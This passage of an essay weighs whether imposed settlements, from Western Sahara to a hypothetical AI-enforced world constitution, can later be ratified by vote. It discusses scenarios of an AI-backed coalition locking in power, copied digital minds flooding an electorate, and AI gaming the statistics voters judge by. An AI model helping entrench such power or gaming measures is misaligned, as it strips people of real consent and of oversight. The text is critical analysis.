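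In 2003 the UN's envoy, the former American secretary of state James Baker, proposed a referendum open to everyone who had lived in Western Sahara since the end of 1999, which would have given many Moroccan settlers a vote. Polisario surprised most observers by accepting. Morocco refused because independence would still have been on the ballot. In October 2025 the Security Council backed talks based on Morocco's plan for autonomy under Moroccan sovereignty. Someone who was 18 at the time of the 1974 Spanish census is now about 70.

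Political theorists call this the boundary problem, a name from a 1983 article by Frederick Whelan. The founders of a new state face it too, since they can't hold a vote on who may vote without first deciding who may take part. One common proposal is to give a say to everyone whose interests the decision affects. In Western Sahara that would include the exiles, but also many people in Morocco and Algeria. Another is to include everyone who must obey the resulting laws. That would include the settlers but not the exiles, so it rewards a ruler for moving people in and out.

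### Voters made to order

Settlers can change their minds, and their children may turn against the government that brought them. A ruler who could manufacture voters would run less risk. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom discuss this possibility in "Sharing the World with Digital Minds" (2021), which is about AI systems whose interests would matter morally. Nobody knows whether any existing system qualifies. They point out that anyone with enough hardware can copy software quickly and exactly, so a population of digital minds could grow as much in a fraction of a human lifetime as a human population would in centuries. In "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society" (2022), they conclude that if someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, we must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of such minds.

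Suppose people reject a settlement by seven million votes to three million. Its supporters then copy a digital mind that favours it, doubling the number of minds every day from one to 4,194,304 after 22 days. If each has a vote and runs just long enough to cast it, the settlement wins by 7,194,304 to 7,000,000, or 50.7 per cent, though no human has changed sides.

Approval from four million identical copies of a mind is about as much evidence that the settlement is good as approval from one, and it is no evidence if the designers built the mind to approve. But the copies might also have interests and have to live under the laws, and refusing them any vote could leave a vast population with no say in how it is governed.

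One compromise is to let all copies of the same original share a single vote, which in this example puts support back at 30 per cent. A designer could evade that by making four million slightly different minds. The rule would also become unfair over time, because copies that have lived apart for years may no longer agree.

Bostrom and Shulman doubt that informed consent would reliably protect even AIs as capable as human adults. Someone might engineer the consent, or one unusually compliant mind might copy itself into a huge exploited class. This is an extreme case of Parfit's problem, because a mind built to approve of its rulers might never have existed under any other design. It could sincerely say it was glad they made it, as the man who wrote to *The Times* was glad to be alive. Hurley and Weinberg's reply applies too, since the mind can benefit from existing and still have a complaint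 about how its makers treat it.

### Choosing the electorate

Limiting the vote to people who were present when the settlement was imposed has the great advantage that the ruler can't add voters. These people are also the only ones who can waive their own complaints about how the settlement began. But the electorate shrinks as they die. After sixty or seventy years, a few thousand old people would be deciding for millions, and a ruler who expected to lose could delay the vote until they had died.

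If the question is whether the government may go on ruling, it makes more sense to let everyone it now governs vote, because they all have to live under it. That includes settlers' children, who chose neither the annexation nor their birthplace. But this is also the electorate that a ruler can most easily enlarge with settlers or copies.

Requiring a majority in both groups would stop a ruler from winning that way. In the annexed territory example, 69 per cent support among current residents wouldn't outweigh 20 per cent support among those present at the start. But each group would then have a veto, and a deadlock favours whatever arrangement stays in force without a decision. In Western Sahara, the lack of a vote has left Morocco in control of most of the territory. The double majority protects the original residents only if a settlement that fails to win both votes lapses, as Jefferson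 would have wanted. That could leave the gap in government that worried Madison.

The voting rules for the 1999 UN referendum in East Timor, which Indonesia had invaded in 1975, avoided both difficulties. People could vote that August if they were born in the territory, had a parent who was, or had married someone in either group. The rules included exiles and any settlers' children who had been born there and were old enough to vote, but excluded most of the settlers themselves. About 78 per cent of voters rejected autonomy within Indonesia. Militias supported by the Indonesian army then killed more than a thousand people, and the UN governed the territory until it became independent in 2002.

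The rule was hard on a settler who had lived there for twenty years, but it kept Indonesia from enlarging the electorate quickly. It also helped that only 24 years had passed since the invasion. After another two or three generations, locally born descendants of settlers might have outnumbered everyone else, and the same rule could have produced a majority for Indonesia.

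## Could a settlement imposed with advanced AI be ratified later

Nobody has yet used advanced AI to impose a political settlement. But a smaller version of the question has already come up, which is whether using AI counts as accepting the way companies are developing it.

### A billion users

More than a billion people were using AI tools by late 2025, according to DataReportal's *Digital 2026*. In July 2026, OpenAI said that it alone had more than a billion active users (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, 2026). Since most of these people could have chosen not to use AI, one might read the figures as approval.

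Americans sound less content when asked. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September poll of 2,140 adults by the research centre AP-NORC. Sixty-four per cent thought AI was developing too quickly, 8 per cent too slowly, and about a quarter at the right pace. On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, which house the computers that train and run AI models. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that 40 of the results went against data centres. Voters approved 27 measures that limited or opposed them, including five complete bans, and rejected 13 that would have favoured them.

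The local votes are weak evidence of what people think about AI itself. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that voters worried about water, electricity, land and noise, so someone could vote against a data centre in her own town and welcome it elsewhere. Such measures also tend to reach the ballot where people are already angry. The poll is better evidence, but it covers only one country, and a person who thinks AI is moving too fast may not want it to stop.

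Using a chatbot fails most of Simmons's conditions for tacit consent. Users accept terms of service, but those terms only cover their accounts. Nobody asks them whether the company should build a more powerful model next year, and they have no set period in which to object. Giving up a chatbot is easy for some users but hard for those whose employers require it. Quitting is also a weak form of refusal, because even people who have never used a chatbot will live with AI's effects on their jobs and government.

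Simmons separates deliberate signs of consent from acts that only imply it, for instance because they suggest that a person would have agreed if asked. He requires a deliberate act because consent is supposed to protect people from becoming bound without knowing it. Heavy use of AI could at most imply consent, and the poll is some evidence that many people would not have agreed to the present pace.

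Voters in Grove City, Ohio, chose a better method that November. According to Bonatesta, a development there now needs voters' approval if it would cover more than 50 acres or exceed set limits on electricity and water. If residents approve a data centre under that rule, they will have voted on that specific project before anyone builds it.

### A world constitution with a promised vote

Suppose a coalition of governments and companies has AI far ahead of everyone else's and believes a rival's project is about to cause a catastrophe. It uses its AI to shut the project down, disarms every army except its own and imposes a world constitution. AI systems enforce the constitution and run much of the economy. The coalition promises a referendum in twenty years. Wars stop, poverty falls, and 80 per cent of voters approve the constitution in the referendum.

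In the past, an imposed constitution that lasted twenty years had at least survived many chances to fail. Constitutions written under military occupation typically didn't last that long. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) explains how AI could remove the usual causes of failure if it can do any task as well and as cheaply as a person.

| What has brought governments down | Example | How AI could remove it |
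|---|---|---|
| Foreign powers | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lost a war after 12 years | A world government would have no foreign rivals |
| Ageing and death | New leaders changed course in the Soviet Union and China | Medicine might end ageing, and AI systems can be copied and needn't die |
| New technology | The printing press helped Protestantism spread | The rulers could be so far ahead that no invention would let a rival overtake them |
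| Rebellion | Soldiers join a coup, or stand by and let it happen | AI systems could replace the people whose support the rulers need |

Finnveden and colleagues argue that this is feasible but do not claim that it is likely. They assume that someone has learned to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals their makers intend. Otherwise, they think AI systems with goals of their own are more likely to end up in charge, and the coalition would have no power to submit to a vote. They also cite an analysis in which the researcher Anders Sandberg found that the average dictator would rule only four years longer if ageing were eliminated, so ageing may do less to end dictatorships than it seems.

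Whether people could have rebelled matters most for ratification. Even Hume's usurper needed soldiers and tax collectors who would obey him, so his survival showed that some people were willing to serve him. If machines do that work, twenty years without a rebellion show only that nobody was able to resist.

A settlement can also gradually become harder to remove. Finnveden and colleagues point out that rulers could first secure a few decades of stability and later extend that to centuries. In its first year, the coalition might sincerely intend to hold an open vote, then spend the next twenty years closing security gaps, each for a sensible reason, until nobody could carry out a vote to replace the settlement.

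The same technology could make the promise of a referendum more believable. Nothing held General Zia to his promise of early elections in Pakistan. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that groups who distrust one another might jointly design AI systems to enforce a compromise, and that an institution could resist all change except through a few accepted means, such as democratic voting. The coalition could build systems that hold the referendum on the promised date, carry out the result and reject any order to cancel the vote. No earlier founders could have offered such a guarantee, but its value would depend on whether outsiders could check the systems and on who had defined a fair vote.

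### The five tests

To meet the test of knowledge, voters must understand what they are approving. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of government have always assumed that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. Legislators can hold a central bank to account because they can see whether inflation is near its target and can follow the bank's explanations. Much more capable AI could break this assumption if its reasoning were opaque, meaning that people can't inspect it, as when the developer of a tool used in American criminal sentencing kept its workings a trade secret. Disclosure or better tools could solve that problem. But they wouldn't help if the reasoning were incomprehensible, meaning that people couldn't follow it even with full access.

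Voters could instead judge the constitution by its results, which Rost considers the most promising route to legitimacy for AI in government. But they would need some idea of what would have happened without it, and if an AI has reorganized the whole world, they have little to compare the results with. The AI could also predict which statistics voters will look at and improve those.

Rost's worry seems too pessimistic about much of what a constitution does. People can tell whether the police jail critics, and whether they have enough to eat, without following any AI's reasoning. The worry is much more serious for the coalition's main claim, that it prevented a catastrophe, because perhaps only the coalition's own AI systems could assess that. Its human leaders might not be able to assess it either, so even honest leaders could mislead the voters.

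Freedom to refuse depends partly on privacy. Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant institution would need few resources to watch anyone who might threaten it. The ballot could still be secret, but an AI system that has talked to a woman every day for twenty years can probably guess how she will vote. Even without a threat of punishment, voters have to consider what would happen if they rejected the settlement. If only the coalition's systems are preventing a new arms race, they may vote yes out of fear. AI could also make refusal easier, since a very rich world could afford to let dissenting regions govern themselves.

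A referendum gives a clear sign of consent, but the coalition might be tempted to use AI to predict the result instead of holding one. Finnveden and colleagues describe storing enough data about an institution's original stakeholders to predict what they would have thought about later questions. The coalition could do the same for the whole population and announce that a simulated vote was 83 per cent in favour. Even an accurate forecast would show only hypothetical consent.

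It is harder to work out who has the right to consent when the settlement covers the world. Eighty per cent of voters worldwide could approve it while nine in ten voters in one country reject it. The American Constitution left a state that voted no outside the union, at least formally, but a constitution meant to stop anyone anywhere from building dangerous AI can't easily do that. The coalition might also add digital voters. Medicine that ended ageing could help, because most of the people the coalition had wronged would still be alive to waive their complaints or press them, although the coalition's leaders would still be alive too.

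Independence would suffer even if the coalition never used AI to persuade anyone. East Germans could compare their country with West Germany, but people living under a world constitution would have no foreign country to compare with their own. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan's view that Soviet party members lost faith in their system because people in freer societies were obviously richer and happier. They add that an institution could protect even incoherent principles by preventing the philosophical work that would expose the incoherence. Voters who had never met a good argument against the constitution might approve it overwhelmingly, but their approval would count for very little.

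### When a no changes nothing

Suppose the coalition improves on this by holding a free, secret and well-informed vote, but by then nobody can switch off or replace the systems that enforce the constitution. If the majority votes no, the coalition will apologize, but the systems will continue to enforce the constitution.

Refusal could usually achieve more in earlier ratifications. If too few states had ratified in 1788, the Articles of Confederation would have stayed in force. Southern legislatures that rejected the Fourteenth Amendment brought military rule on their states, but they also forced Congress to find another way to get it ratified. Where people had no real choice at the start, they could often change things later. Japan can still amend its constitution, and Fijians eventually voted Bainimarama out.

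Voters could still sincerely vote yes. Some would be like Locke's man in the locked room, who doesn't want to leave. Others would vote yes because they saw no point in voting no, or because they had warmed to what they couldn't avoid, as Laurin's subjects did. No one could tell these groups apart from the vote count. The coalition would also go ahead whatever the result, so the vote would be more like a survey than a request for permission. A no result would still matter morally, because it would show that the coalition was ruling without authorization.

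Irreversibility is less of an obstacle to forgiveness. If the contractor who painted your house had also cut down an old oak, nobody could restore it, but you could decide not to hold it against him. Similarly, people who lived through the takeover could waive their own complaints about it, though one would want to be sure they weren't doing so to please their rulers. The coalition might therefore find it easier to be forgiven for the takeover than to get permission to keep ruling.

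A working power of repeal might not be enough either. Lock-in usually means that a settlement has become impossible or prohibitively difficult to change. Finnveden and colleagues instead define it by how predictable the long-run future has become, partly because it is hard to say what options people have if someone created them to dislike certain changes. By their definition, a constitution that voters could repeal any year is locked in if they will almost certainly never want to. They admit that the definition also covers a thoughtful society that has reflected on its values and is unlikely to change its mind. That society's approval would deserve respect, but to distinguish it from engineered approval we would have to know how its people came to think as they do.

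### Asking first or acting first

One response is to demand approval before anyone gains such power. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technology, published a *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a ban on developing AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, until there is broad scientific consensus that this will be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Rost reports over 133,000 signatories. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that 64 per cent of respondents in the organizers' own polling agreed with the Statement and 5 per cent supported the status quo. One signatory argues in *The perpetual technological cage* that without a global consensus everyone will share the risks but not the benefits.

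The Statement is about building a technology rather than imposing a constitution, but if companies need public support before they build superintelligence, a coalition would seem to need at least as much before using it to govern everyone. The Statement leaves open whose support counts and how to measure it. A poll of Americans, a vote in the UN General Assembly and a world referendum could produce different results. Someone would also have to enforce the ban on countries whose people opposed it, so those who want approval first may have to impose a policy on people who haven't approved it.

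A defender of the coalition could answer that no founding has met this standard. Hume made much the same point about the English settlement of 1689. The defender could add that if a catastrophe is weeks away, it might kill everyone before a referendum can be held.

The argument from history is weaker than it looks, because people could correct earlier settlements. Americans abolished slavery by amendment, though it took a war, and Germans and Japanese could in principle have replaced their postwar constitutions. If nobody can undo a settlement imposed with advanced AI, its founders can't excuse a poor beginning by saying that later generations might repair it.

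The argument from emergency is better, but it justifies much less than a constitution. Rost describes the Roman office of dictator, which gave one man full authority in a crisis for at most six months, and only to preserve the existing order. Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, dealt with a military threat in sixteen days and resigned. The coalition's twenty years are forty times the Roman limit. The coalition could reply that its emergency doesn't end, since someone might build a dangerous system at any time. That may justify a continuing ban on such systems, with regular review, but not a new world legislature.

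Rost thinks the Roman arrangement worked because the dictator lived among people who could shame or punish him, and that emergency powers have tended to persist where such restraints weakened. An AI-backed coalition might face no such restraints. Rost also expects an effective response to a crisis to make later approval likely, even if those who responded exceeded their authority. Voters grateful for their survival might approve the constitution along with the rescue, so the ballot should at least ask about the two separately.

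### What would make the later vote mean something

The coalition could write safeguards into the constitution on its first day, while it still doesn't know who will want what in twenty years.

The simplest safeguard is expiry by default. The constitution lapses in year twenty unless voters renew it, so the coalition would lose power by delaying the vote. Rost's hypothetical AI authority also needs regular reauthorization, so a single approval would not be permanent. But the coalition may announce a new emergency in year nineteen, or voters may renew the constitution because they fear the gap that would follow. The founders could reduce that fear by setting out a temporary order to take over, limited as South Africa's interim constitution was. Expiry also fails if the enforcement systems keep running after their legal authority ends, so people outside the coalition must be able to shut them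 down.

Some regions could keep their own parliaments, courts and officials, with enough money and expertise to govern themselves if the constitution lapsed. Voters would then have an alternative to return to, and something to compare with a world government that would otherwise have no rival. The coalition could make that comparison unfair by denying those regions technology and then pointing to their poverty. Even if it didn't, Rost expects local institutions to lose their role gradually as people see a more capable system do the job better. After twenty years, few people may remember how to run a tax office. A region might also use its freedom to build the kind of AI the coalition was trying to stop.

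Fixing the electorate in advance would keep the coalition from choosing voters once it knew how they would vote. The coalition could publish the rule in its first year, for example one vote for each human adult and a separate majority in every region the constitution is to bind. A region that voted no would then leave, so it would need a working alternative. But the coalition would write this rule when it was most powerful and understood the future least. The rule might shut out digital minds that turned out to have a real claim to vote, and it wouldn't stop the coalition from influencing how the fixed electorate votes.

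To get independent information, voters would need advisers whom the coalition neither pays nor controls, and who have access to its records and to AI that can analyse them. Rost suggests that several AI systems with different objectives could check one another. Finnveden and colleagues describe giving copies of a system the same evidence in different orders and comparing their conclusions. They propose this to keep an institution's values from drifting, but auditors could use it to test the claim that the takeover prevented a catastrophe. However, systems trained on similar data may make the same mistakes, and if two of them disagree about something no human can follow, voters can only decide which to trust. The constitution might also ban an AI strong enough to check the coalition's AI.

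The coalition could show that a refusal counts by holding smaller votes before the ratification vote. In year five it might ask whether to keep one of its taxes, and abolish the tax if people said no. Voters would learn that they could say no safely and that the AI systems obeyed them. A cynical coalition would willingly lose a few minor votes to win trust for the ratification vote, so at least one of the earlier votes should concern a power it would hate to give up.
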